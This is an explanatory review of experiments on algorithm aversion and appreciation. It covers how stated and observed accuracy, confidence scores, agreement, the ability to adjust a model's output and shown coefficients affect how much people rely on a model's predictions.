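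This is weak evidence that expertise itself makes people ignore good advice. The two groups also differed in other ways (67 of the 70 professionals were men, for example), and accuracy was measured on only three events. One was whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016. The advice put the chance at 12% and the event happened, so ignoring the advice on that question would have been a good idea. The low weight the professionals gave to advice is more informative than their accuracy scores, because they gave low weight to human advice too. This suggests that they were confident in their own judgement, rather than especially averse to algorithms.

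### How both results can hold

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still prefer their own judgment to both. In the first photograph experiment, participants on average gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and their own first guess 0.55. When the advice came from other people, they gave it 0.30 and their first guess 0.70.

The studies also differ in what participants had seen. Logg and colleagues never showed the adviser's past errors, and they point out that Dietvorst's participants had either preferred the model or been indifferent until they saw it perform. Set side by side, the results look like this:

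| Choice | Before seeing the model perform | After seeing both perform |
|---|---|---|
| The model or another participant | 88% chose the model (airline task) | Share roughly 24 points lower (admissions task) |
| The model or oneself | 66% chose the model (airline task) | Share roughly 40 points lower (admissions task), 13 to 15 points lower (airline task) |

The figures in the right-hand column come from comparisons within Dietvorst's own studies, so they can't be meaningfully subtracted from those on the left. Both rows show a fall, and the two columns don't contradict each other. Which column matters more depends on the job. For example, a shop manager sees the forecast's errors every evening, while an analyst predicting a conflict may wait years to see one.

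People can favour an algorithm's advice over a person's and still under-use it. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 participants exactly where the advice came from. One group received a randomly chosen person's guess, and the other received an estimate from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's guesses. The formula for the best weight gives 0.5 for the single guess, because a random stranger is on average as accurate as the participant. For an average of 314 guesses it gives 314 ÷ 315, or almost 1, and errors that everyone shares don't change this. Participants gave the person's guess a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.34. The algorithm therefore received 0.10 more weight than the person, but its weight was 0.66 below the best value, compared with 0.26 below for the person.

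Researchers could correctly describe this behaviour as algorithm appreciation if they compared only the two advisers, and as severe under-use of the algorithm if they compared the behaviour with the most accurate policy.

### Preferences in 163 studies

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is the largest attempt to settle when people prefer advice from AI and when they prefer advice from humans. It is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. According to the paper, the preference depends on whether people think AI is more capable than humans at the task and whether they think the task requires personalisation, meaning attention to what is particular about an individual.

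The meta-analysis measures preferences as Cohen's d, the difference between average responses to AI and to humans in standard deviations. Where people see AI as more capable and personalisation as unnecessary, they prefer AI by 0.27. Otherwise they prefer humans by 0.50. By the usual conventions the first is a small effect and the second a medium one. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further, after dropping eight outliers:

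| AI seen as more capable? | Personalisation seen as necessary? | Results pooled | Preference for AI (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 106 | 0.27 |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | −0.43 |
| No | Yes | 181 | −0.36 |
| No | No | 92 | −0.47 |

The bottom two rows are unsurprising, because people would hesitate to use an adviser they thought less capable. The second row is more interesting because people think the AI is better at the task but still want a human. For example, a patient might believe that a program reads scans more accurately but still prefer a doctor because they feel the program would miss something about their own case. This row is based on only 27 results from 14 samples.

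Even under the favourable conditions, people may not prefer algorithmic advice. For a new study in the top row, the supplement gives an 80% prediction interval from −0.14 to 0.67, so a mild preference for human advice would not be surprising.

None of these figures measures under-use. The studies cover job interviews, restaurant robots, self-driving cars and machine-written news as well as forecasts, and many record attitudes instead of decisions. Appreciation was also stronger for attitudes than for behaviour. More fundamentally, d compares responses to AI with responses to humans without accounting for which was more accurate. A person who correctly chose a human over a less accurate algorithm would still count towards aversion. The perceived capability of the AI is more relevant, but people can misjudge that too.

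### High stakes, judged answers and paid forecasts

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have found aversion, indifference and excessive enthusiasm, depending on what participants had to do.

Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, offered laboratory participants an algorithm that was recognisably better than a human expert. Participants were less willing to use it when the decision was particularly important. Spiwoks, a member of the same team, and other co-authors had found the same pattern in 2023 by changing how they framed the decision. If only accuracy mattered, people should be more willing to use the algorithm for important decisions, because refusing the better adviser does more harm when mistakes are serious.

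Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, warns against treating all resistance to AI as irrational, because it can express a principled concern for human agency or dignity. This concern would plausibly grow with the stakes of the decision. It would explain why people refuse a more accurate algorithm, but their decisions would still be less accurate.

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no aversion when people judged finished answers. In this online experiment, 349 people in the UK each marked five answers to economics questions as correct or incorrect, earning 50 pence for each one they marked accurately. Some read that the answers came from academic economists, others read that they came from AI chatbots, and the rest read nothing about the source. The answers were the same regardless of the stated source, with three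 right and two wrong. Participants accepted about as many answers attributed to chatbots as to economists, whether the questions had a clear mathematical solution or called for judgement.

The experiment could easily have missed a small bias. For the mathematical questions, Antoniou's equivalence test counted the two sources as equivalent if they differed by up to 0.75 answers out of five, or 15 percentage points in the acceptance rate. The task also left out much of what seems to drive aversion elsewhere, because participants had no answer of their own to defend and had not seen either source make mistakes.

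Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) found in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* that people paid too much for an algorithm's advice. They showed 311 students in Osaka ten graphs, each of a share price over 12 months, and asked them to forecast the price 30 days later. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, with one point deducted for each percentage point of error. Students could then buy advice before forecasting the same ten prices again. Depending on the group, the advice came from a machine-learning algorithm, the average forecast of 198 certified analysts or the average forecast of 233 earlier students.

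Hanaki and colleagues measured how much each student valued the advice by asking for the most they would pay for it, from 0 to 10 points. The computer then drew a random price for each graph. If the price was no higher than the student's maximum, the student bought the advice at that price, and otherwise did not get it. Answering honestly is the best strategy, because students who overstate their maximum risk paying more than the advice is worth to them, and those who understate it risk missing a bargain.

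| Source of advice | Average maximum price | Improvement in forecast when bought | Improvement minus price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 | 0.07 | −3.08 |
| Analysts | 4.21 | 0.94 | −2.17 |
| Students | 3.02 | 1.21 | −1.43 |

The students offered the most money for the algorithm's advice, which was the worst available. They moved about 80% of the way towards its forecast, as far as they moved towards the analysts'. On average, any positive maximum price for the algorithm's advice would have led to a loss, so the students over-used this algorithm.

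In a second experiment, 201 participants completed 20 rounds and saw after each one how accurate the advice had been, even if they had not bought it. The amounts they offered fell over time but stayed too high, especially for the algorithm. Dietvorst's participants, by contrast, gave up on a good model after seeing ten or fifteen errors. One possible reason for the difference is that buying advice does not commit anyone to following it. Participants offered similar amounts for both kinds of advice, so the prices alone did not reveal their preference for human experts. Once they had bought the advice, they moved 59% to 62% of the way towards the algorithm's and 71% to 77% of the way towards the analysts'.

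### Letting people adjust the output

If people refuse a model because they can't step in when it looks wrong, giving them some control might help. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants predicted high-school students' percentile scores on a mathematics test or ranked states by number of airline passengers. The researchers told them the model's average error, then let them choose between using only their own forecasts and using the model's. If they chose the model, some had to accept its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust each one by a limited amount or replace 10 of the 20.

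| Study | Participants | No changes allowed | Limited adjustment of every forecast | Free changes to 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory | 288 | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| Airline passengers, online | 1,040 | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| Test scores, online | 816 | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) | Not offered |

The last row is the most surprising. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles raised the share choosing the model by 21 points, even though 2 percentiles is very little compared with the model's average error of 17.5. People who could adjust by up to 10 were barely more likely to choose it. Participants also adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed, averaging about 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and 1.3 when it was 2.

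More people choosing the model usually meant more accurate forecasts, with one exception. In the airline study, people who could replace 10 forecasts outright chose the model as often as those with limited adjustments, but did no better than people who could not change anything. Some of them used their ten replacements to depart a long way from the model. A limit on the size of each change protects accuracy better than a limit on the number of changes. (Managers who can override a model at work often have neither limit.)

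A fourth study tested whether the effect lasts after people see how the model performs, the point at which the 2015 participants had turned away from algorithms. People made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, more tolerant of its errors and more likely to choose it again than those who had to use it unchanged.

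All these gains are relative to offering people the model on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Some participants in the first two studies instead saw the model's forecast beside each case and could use it as they liked, which is how many professionals receive recommendations. They forecast more accurately than people given the take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the test-score study, their forecasts were 8.2 percentiles from the model's, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing it. In the airline study, the distances were 2.6 and 7.9 ranks. If the two groups would have started from similar guesses, these figures correspond to weights on the model's forecast of very roughly 0.56 and 0.67, well above what Logg and colleagues usually found. Participants may have been more willing to use the forecast because they had not had to state a first answer, which they might then have defended.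 These studies give little reason to expect much from a right to adjust in an office that already shows its staff every recommendation, because those staff can already adjust.

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found a small average benefit of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with a benefit of 0.55 standard deviations. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of two such changes: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and presenting the task as more objective.

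Neither of these changes helps people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, so both would probably lead them to accept more bad advice as well as more good advice. The message about satisfied users could also have helped sell the stock forecasts in Osaka, where buyers already overestimated the algorithm.

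## Experiments that vary how accurate the model is

Dietvorst's participants turned away from a good model after watching it make errors one at a time, but this doesn't show how people respond to accuracy itself. Experimenters can test that by giving everyone the same recommendations and varying only what they learn about the model's past accuracy. People who used that information well would follow a model that had been right 90% of the time far more often than one that had been right 60% of the time.

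### What users read and what they see

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,994 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read descriptions of 40 real speed dates, which gave one dater's age and field of study, what they wanted in a partner and how they had rated the person they met. For each date, participants predicted whether that dater wanted a second meeting, saw a model's yes-or-no prediction, and could then change their answer.

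Some participants read nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read a stated accuracy of 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, which was the share of people in a large set of earlier speed daters for whom the model had predicted correctly. These figures were all true, because the researchers had trained four models with those scores. The four models made the same predictions on the 40 dates. Half the participants also earned ten cents for every correct final answer, which made no detectable difference.

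After participants had judged 20 dates, a screen showed them their own accuracy so far and the model's, but not which answers had been right. The model's observed accuracy was 80% for everyone. Participants then judged the other 20 dates and afterwards rated how much they had trusted the model in each half.

Yin and colleagues measured the effect of stated accuracy with eta squared, the share of all the variation between participants that goes with the factor the experimenters changed:

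| Effect of stated accuracy on | Before the feedback | After the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Switch rate | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 |

The top left figure means that stated accuracy accounted for 3.6% of the differences in how often people agreed with the model. All six effects were statistically significant, but those measured after the feedback were about a fifth as large. The "before" figure for trust is the least reliable, because participants gave both ratings at the end and had to remember how they had felt before seeing the scores.

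Before the feedback, participants behaved much the same whether they had read no accuracy figure, 60% or 70%. Those who had read 90% or 95% followed the model more. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) puts the agreement rate at about 75% for the lower levels and 80% for the higher ones, and the switch rate of people who read no figure at about 30%. If nobody abandoned an answer they shared with the model, participants and the model would have agreed from the start on about 64% of dates. The five-point rise in agreement then implies that the switch rate rose from 30% to about 44%.

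Even 44% is low for this task, because nearly all participants would have done better by copying the model than by judging alone. Only 68 of the 1,994 matched its accuracy in the first half.

### Comparing two scores

All ten groups agreed with the model more often after the feedback, including people who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. The model's failure to reach its stated accuracy therefore can't alone explain how their reliance changed. Yin and colleagues found that the data best fitted the explanation that people compare the model's score with their own and rely on it more if it did better.

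The most useful evidence comes from participants who had read that the model was 60% accurate and scored between 60% and 80% themselves, beating the model's stated accuracy but not its observed accuracy. After the feedback, their switch rates rose by 15 points in the flat-fee group and by 11 in the group that also earned bonuses. This analysis was exploratory, and because everyone received feedback, practice or tiredness may also have contributed. Still, the result suggests that a summary of both scores can encourage people to use a better model, whereas Dietvorst's run of individual errors discouraged them. Participants here could also always keep their own answer, which may have made the model easier to accept.

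Two further experiments varied the observed accuracy. In one, with 757 participants, the model scored either 55% or 100%. People who saw it score 100% still followed it more when its stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%. Among those who saw it score 55%, the stated accuracy had no detectable effect. When a model with a stated accuracy of 90% scored 55%, even people who had scored below 55% themselves did not rely on it significantly more.

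In the other experiment, 1,042 participants saw the model score 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half, then all received the same recommendations in the second half. Participants who had seen a higher score followed the model more, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

Giving this much weight to 20 cases is risky. A model that is right 80% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-five chance of scoring 70% or less on any 20 cases. An unlucky start could lead people to under-use a good model, especially if nobody tells them how uncertain a short record is.

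### Adding a confidence score

Many models can give each prediction a confidence score, which estimates the chance that the prediction is right. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the speed-dating task to compare the effects of these scores with those of overall accuracy. Their 1,224 participants saw confidence scores that were either all between 0.5 and 0.8 or all between 0.8 and 1. The model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and it was right in 55% or 95% of the cases in the first half. In the second half, everyone received the same 20 recommendations, 16 of which were right. After each case, participants also estimated the chance that the model was right.

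The table gives the effects in the second half, in standard deviations:

| Change | Belief that the model is right | Agreement rate | Switch rate | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence scores | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Observed accuracy of 95% instead of 55% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

High confidence scores made people think the model's predictions were more likely to be right, but did not reliably change how often people followed the predictions or how much they said they trusted the model. The first half showed the same pattern. Stated accuracy modestly affected how often people followed the predictions, and observed accuracy affected it much more.

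Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that participants may have used the confidence score as a starting point when estimating the chance that the model was right, since both numbers ran from 0 to 1. People may also switch to the model's prediction only when their belief in it passes some threshold, so a stronger belief need not change what they do. Or they may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as a guess. In this experiment, ignoring the confidence scores was a small mistake, because for three of the four models the scores were only weakly related to whether a prediction was right. The experiment also compared people who saw only high scores with people who saw only low ones. A user who sees both might well follow predictions with high scores more often than those with low scores.

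Rechkemmer and Yin's supplement gives an eta squared of 0.007 for the effect of stated accuracy on agreement in the first half of the experiment. This figure compares people who read that the model was 60% accurate with people who read 90%, and covers only the four groups whose model was right in 55% of the cases in that half. Yin and colleagues coincidentally report the same figure for five levels of stated accuracy after the feedback.

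Raising the stated accuracy by 30 percentage points increased agreement by an average of 2.9 points, which is the 0.007 result expressed in percentages. This is 0.17 standard deviations, since one standard deviation in agreement was about 17 points. The switch rate rose by 5.5 points.

This small effect is poor evidence of harmful under-use. The model was right in 55% of these cases, and participants working alone were right in about 54%, so they had almost nothing to gain by following it more. The groups whose model was 95% accurate had far more to gain, but stated accuracy had no larger effect on agreement in those groups (eta squared of 0.005). Its effect on switching was somewhat larger, at 0.30 standard deviations.

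Observed accuracy had more influence. If people varied as much in the second half as in the first, they agreed with a model that had scored 95% roughly 6 percentage points more often than with one that had scored 55%, and switched to its answer roughly 24 points more often. Agreement therefore rises with accuracy, but by much less than accuracy does, even when people have seen the model's score.

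### Explaining what 75% means

Perhaps people respond weakly to stated accuracy because a percentage means little to them. To test this, He and colleagues asked 281 participants to each decide whether to approve ten loan applications, using details such as income and credit history. Participants decided on each application alone, then again after seeing a system's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation, and a second was also told that the system was 75% accurate. A third group was given the 75% figure and also told that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against Covid.

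Neither the percentage nor the comparisons detectably changed reliance. Final accuracy was 54% with the recommendation alone, 55% with the percentage and 48% with a comparison. The system was right in seven of the ten cases, so a participant who copied it every time would have scored 70%.

Participants who knew the subject of their comparison well felt they understood the system better. But the group shown comparisons did not report better understanding overall than the other groups, and He and colleagues did not test what participants actually understood. A quarter of those who disliked the comparisons said the percentage was enough. In a second study, 248 people saw all three comparisons in turn. They were far more familiar with weather forecasts than with French trains, but relied on the system equally with either comparison.

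He and colleagues think participants probably overestimated their own skill. This is plausible, since 20 people who tried the task without advice scored only 43%, but the experiment did not measure how good participants thought they were. The comparison may also have acted as a warning, drawing attention to the system's errors but not to the participants' own. One participant wrote that even weather experts can't always be sure.

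Following the model more often would not have prevented all of the participants' mistakes, which were split almost equally between rejecting right recommendations and accepting wrong ones. Given the scores, this means that participants agreed with about two-thirds of the right recommendations and four-fifths of the wrong ones. This can happen because, on a yes-or-no question, people who are usually wrong will tend to give the same first answer as a wrong model.

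The 75% figure had no effect, just as stated accuracies of 60% and 70% made no difference in the speed-dating results. Accuracy information did have an effect in a more recent study, *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026), which compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine an algorithm with human judgement. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. When given explicit accuracy information, they used advice from all three sources more, and they used the more accurate sources most, whatever their type.

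Vague expectations about accuracy therefore seem to matter less than a specific figure. People who thought a given source was more accurate also used it more, but this is only a correlation. People who like taking advice may both rate a source as more accurate and use it more. Using the better source more also doesn't mean using it enough. Hanaki's participants, for example, were still overpaying for an algorithm's advice after 20 rounds of feedback on its accuracy.

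### Better or worse than the user

In the speed-dating experiments, the model was nearly always more accurate than the user. *On the influence of advice accuracy on trust in algorithmic advice* (2022) reports an experiment that also tested advice no better than the user's own judgement, and advice that was worse. At a German university, 389 people forecast demand for a product in two countries. They received advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or a colleague. After the first forecast, they saw how far off they and the adviser had been. Their own forecasts were off by about 11% on average.

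| Error of the advice | Weight on the algorithm, before and after feedback | Weight on the colleague, before and after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 0.38, then 0.42 | 0.30, then 0.39 |
| 10.7% | 0.42, then 0.41 | 0.44, then 0.28 |
| 15.1% | 0.45, then 0.28 | 0.42, then 0.28 |

Bad advice clearly lowered the weight that people gave the algorithm, but good advice barely raised it. If the algorithm's errors were about half the size of the user's own, the best weight would be around 0.8, on the same assumptions as for the estate agent. Participants gave it about half that weight. But they had seen only one result, which should not have changed their minds much. When the advice was no more accurate than their own estimates, participants gave less weight to a colleague but not to the algorithm, so they were not quicker to abandon an algorithm than a person.

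### When users have only their own opinion to go by

People often receive recommendations without an accuracy figure or feedback. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested whether people in this situation judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure.

A pilot study identified 20 speed dates on which people were confident and mostly gave the same answer. The majority was right on 14 of them. Lu and Yin then made three sets of recommendations, which agreed with the majority on 8, 14 or all 20 dates. Each set contained 14 right answers, so the three models were equally accurate. The 301 participants in the main experiment saw one of the three sets, without any feedback, and then judged ten harder dates, for which all three groups got the same recommendations.

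Participants followed the model more on the harder dates if it had agreed with them more on the earlier ones. The switch rate was 0.49 standard deviations higher for the model that agreed most than for the one that agreed least. Participants also thought the model that agreed more was more accurate and more competent. They followed both its right and wrong recommendations more often, so agreement made them more willing to accept advice in general, but no better at judging when to accept it.

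For example, suppose a user feels sure about 20 cases but is right on only 14. One model gives the same answer as the user every time, so it is also right on 14. Another is right on the 6 cases the user gets wrong and on 12 of the other 14, for a total of 18.

| | Agrees with the user | Actually right | Accuracy as it appears to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that shares the user's mistakes | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 100% |
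| Model that corrects them | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 60% |

The user will distrust the model that could raise their score from 14 to 18 and prefer the one that can't help. Each time the better model corrects a mistake the user is confident about, the model seems wrong to the user.

How misleading agreement is depends on how good the user is. If the user is right with probability p, the model is right with probability q and their errors are independent, they will agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

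p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If a user is right 70% of the time, raising the model's accuracy by 10 percentage points raises how often the two agree by only 4. If the user is right half the time, agreement stays at 50% however accurate the model is. People who judged the loan applications without advice were right 43% of the time, and a better model would agree with such people slightly less often. Agreement is therefore a useful sign of the model's accuracy for people who are usually right when they feel sure, but it is useless or misleading for the people who most need the model's help.

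In another experiment, Lu and Yin varied how sure people felt about the cases on which they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model on cases they felt sure about reduced participants' reliance on it only when they had also felt sure about the cases on which they agreed. When they had mostly agreed with it on cases they were unsure about, these disagreements made no detectable difference. This pattern needs another test, because Lu and Yin had predicted simpler effects and left out about a quarter of the 402 participants to keep the groups comparable.

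In a third experiment, 466 participants saw a model that agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of the confident cases, and then learned that it had been right on 50% or 80% of them. Earlier agreement no longer had a detectable overall effect on how much people followed the model. Those who saw the higher accuracy score followed it more, even though they received only an overall score and no feedback on individual cases. A doctor who learns the truth only about patients sent for a biopsy has no such score for the rest, and may rely on whether the model agrees with the doctor's own judgment.

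## Experiments that show users how the model works

Users who have no feedback and no accuracy figure could still judge a model by its rule if they could see it. Designers hope that showing the rule will make people more willing to accept good recommendations and better at catching bad ones. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested for both effects in four experiments with 3,800 people in the US. The team worked at Microsoft Research, and two of its members also ran the speed-dating experiments on stated accuracy. The team preregistered all four experiments, recording its hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

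### One set of predictions, shown in four ways

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with the help of a model's predictions. They always saw the same eight features of each apartment, including its floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms, maintenance fee and distance from the subway. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results.

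The model used all eight features for some participants and only bathrooms and floor area for others. In each case, half the participants saw the model's coefficients, and the other half saw a black box but knew how many features went into it. A fifth group priced the apartments without a model.

All four groups with a model saw the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour between them had to come from how the model was presented. The researchers gave both models the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area, fitted the other six coefficients with those two held fixed, and chose apartments for which the two models' predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Because the predictions matched, the experiments can't show whether a simple model is worth having when a complex one is more accurate, a choice people often face in practice.

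The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who each earned a flat $2.50. They practised on ten apartments, learning the true price after each. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own price, but didn't learn the true one. The first ten of these apartments were ordinary and the last two were odd. The odd ones came last because people may lose faith in a model after seeing it make a mistake, as Dietvorst's participants did.

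The 2021 version of the paper gives these averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own price and the model's | Error in own price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
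| Eight features, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two coefficients were much better than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001, where t is the difference divided by its standard error). But in the preregistered comparison, they stayed no closer to the model's predictions than people with the eight-feature black box did (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5).

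Participants would have been more accurate if they had stayed closer to the model's predictions. Judging from the published prices, the model's error on these ten apartments was about $165,000. Access to a model reduced participants' average error from $331,000 to about $237,000, a little under 60% of the improvement they could have had by copying its predictions.

The preregistered comparison changes the number of features and the transparency together. An appendix reports the two effects separately, and people followed the model slightly less closely when it was transparent. The final estimates of people who could see the coefficients were about $160,000 from the model's price, compared with $148,000 for people who could not (F(1, 994) = 5.83, p = 0.016). The difference is small, but it is the opposite of what designers hope for.

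The group that saw eight coefficients did worst of the four on every measure, and was worse at guessing the model's predictions than people who saw a black box. One coefficient may have confused them because it subtracted money for each additional room, which offset what the model had already added for bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers noticed this group's poor results only afterwards, and its additional pricing error was only about 1% of the average price.

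### Why three bathrooms broke the model

The two-feature model used this rule:

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The rule predicts $816,000 for a 726-square-foot apartment with one bathroom. The last apartment in the experiment had the same floor area and one bedroom, but three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms raise the prediction by $700,000 to $1,516,000, the same as for a one-bathroom apartment of 1,426 square feet, nearly twice the size. The eight-feature model predicted $1,475,960, so every group saw the same rounded prediction of $1.5 million.

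The bathroom coefficient is reasonable for ordinary apartments. A second or third bathroom usually comes with more bedrooms, and probably a better building, so the coefficient captures much more than the value of the bathroom itself. A third bathroom squeezed into a small one-bedroom apartment brings neither, and it takes up living space. A linear model adds the same $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the rest of the apartment is like, so it can't account for this difference.

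Anyone who can see the $350,000 should be well placed to spot the problem. The researchers themselves used the coefficients to find the flaw, and then invented this apartment to exploit it. They expected participants who saw the coefficients to correct the price more. Instead, those participants stayed closer to it (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The average prices were:

| | Two-feature model | Eight-feature model |
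|---|---|---|
| Coefficients shown | $1.48 million | $1.38 million |
| Black box | $1.36 million | $1.25 million |

Probably none of the groups corrected the price enough. The invented apartment has no true price, but the other odd apartment was real. It had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, and it sold for $649,000, while the two-feature model predicted a price of $1.19 million. People without a model priced it more accurately than people with one, the reverse of what happened with ordinary apartments.

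People who saw the model's coefficients also made larger errors on the real apartment than people who saw a black box (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001), but they did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction. Both results can hold if some of them chose prices above the model's, because the measure of closeness ignored whether a price was above or below the prediction. The measure in the fourth experiment took direction into account.

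### The same experiment at lower prices

New York prices may confuse people who live elsewhere, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten, bringing them close to typical US prices. The results barely changed. People again found the simple transparent model easiest to predict (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001) and again followed it no more closely than the eight-feature black box (t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.626). On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw coefficients again corrected the price less (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001).

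Participants' confidence in the model was less consistent across the two experiments than their behaviour. In the first experiment, they rated how confident they were that each prediction was right, on a five-point scale. Ratings for the simple transparent model were 0.25 points higher than for the eight-feature black box (t(994) = 4.27, p < 0.001), although behaviour did not differ. In the second experiment, the gap shrank from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.07 and was not statistically significant (t(594) = 1.03, p = 0.303), while participants again failed to correct the overpriced apartment. A designer who had surveyed only the first group of users would have concluded that transparency was working.

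### Estimating first, and flagging the odd cases

In the third experiment, 999 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw each apartment again with their own estimate and the model's prediction, and gave a final price, which let the researchers calculate the weight of advice. The researchers also added a group that saw the black-box predictions labeled "Human Expert". This group gave the predictions about the same weight as people who thought they came from a model (t(1005) = −0.38, p = 0.704).

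Participants again gave the simple transparent model no significantly greater weight than the eight-feature black box (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205). This time, seeing the coefficients did not detectably harm their judgments of the three-bathroom apartment (t(798) = −0.19, p = 0.847).

The appendix tables contain a more encouraging result, which the main text does not discuss. With the number of features separated out, transparency affected how much weight people gave the model on ordinary apartments (F(1, 818) = 10.47, p = 0.001). The table does not give the direction, but the signs of the other published tests imply that people who saw coefficients gave the model more weight. If so, people used a good model more with no detectable loss in catching its errors, which is what designers want. But nobody predicted this result, and the corresponding comparison in the first experiment went in the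 opposite direction, so it needs a separate test.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that estimating first had helped because it made people look carefully at each apartment. Without that step, people facing a screen full of numbers might overlook an odd combination of features. The fourth experiment tested this with 800 participants, who saw the two-feature model and no longer had to guess its prediction first. Half of them saw a message above each odd apartment, saying that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take this into account. One odd apartment was the 726-square-foot one used earlier, and the other had three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

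| Average price given | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Coefficients, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |
| Model's prediction before rounding | $1.52 million | $1.14 million |

Without the message, people who saw the model's coefficients priced each apartment about $110,000 higher than people who saw a black box (t(393) = −3.65 and t(395) = −3.51, both p < 0.001). With the message, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment (p = 0.996) and roughly halved for the smaller one, where it was no longer significant (p = 0.101). A rough calculation from these figures suggests that chance is unlikely to explain the change in the gap for the larger apartment but could explain the change for the smaller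 one.

The message also lowered the prices that black-box users gave. But they and the other participants still valued a small one-bedroom apartment at well over a million dollars on average. Flagging removed most of the harm caused by transparency, but probably much less of the harm caused by seeing a bad prediction.

### Overload, anchoring or acceptance

The researchers' explanation combines information overload with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just considered. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction shortly before giving their own price. Those who knew the simple formula guessed accurately. For the three-bathroom apartment, the model's prediction was far too high, so guessing it may have pulled up their own price. But when the fourth experiment left out this step, the gap between the transparent and black-box versions of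 the simple model only fell from $120,000 to $110,000, so the guess explains little of the gap. People surely anchored on the model's prediction itself, but every group saw that number.

Overload is a better explanation, because it accounts for why the flag helped and why the harm vanished among people who had already studied the apartments. It also explains why coefficients caused trouble mainly on odd apartments, since ordinary ones have no unusual features to overlook. But if the quantity of numbers distracted people, eight coefficients should have caused more harm than two. In the first two experiments, people who saw two coefficients gave the three-bathroom apartment a higher average price than people who saw eight. Two coefficients and one subtraction are also not much to read. Perhaps doing even a short calculation draws attention away from the apartment.

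A third possibility is that people accept a price more readily when they can follow how it was calculated. Three times $350,000, plus $726,000, minus $260,000, is about $1.5 million, and people who check this arithmetic may feel they have checked the price. A pilot for the third experiment, in which people saw the model after each estimate, lends this some support. Those who saw the simple formula began to make first estimates closer to the model's predictions before seeing them. They had apparently adopted the formula, and someone who has done so may see nothing wrong with adding $350,000 for each of three bathrooms.

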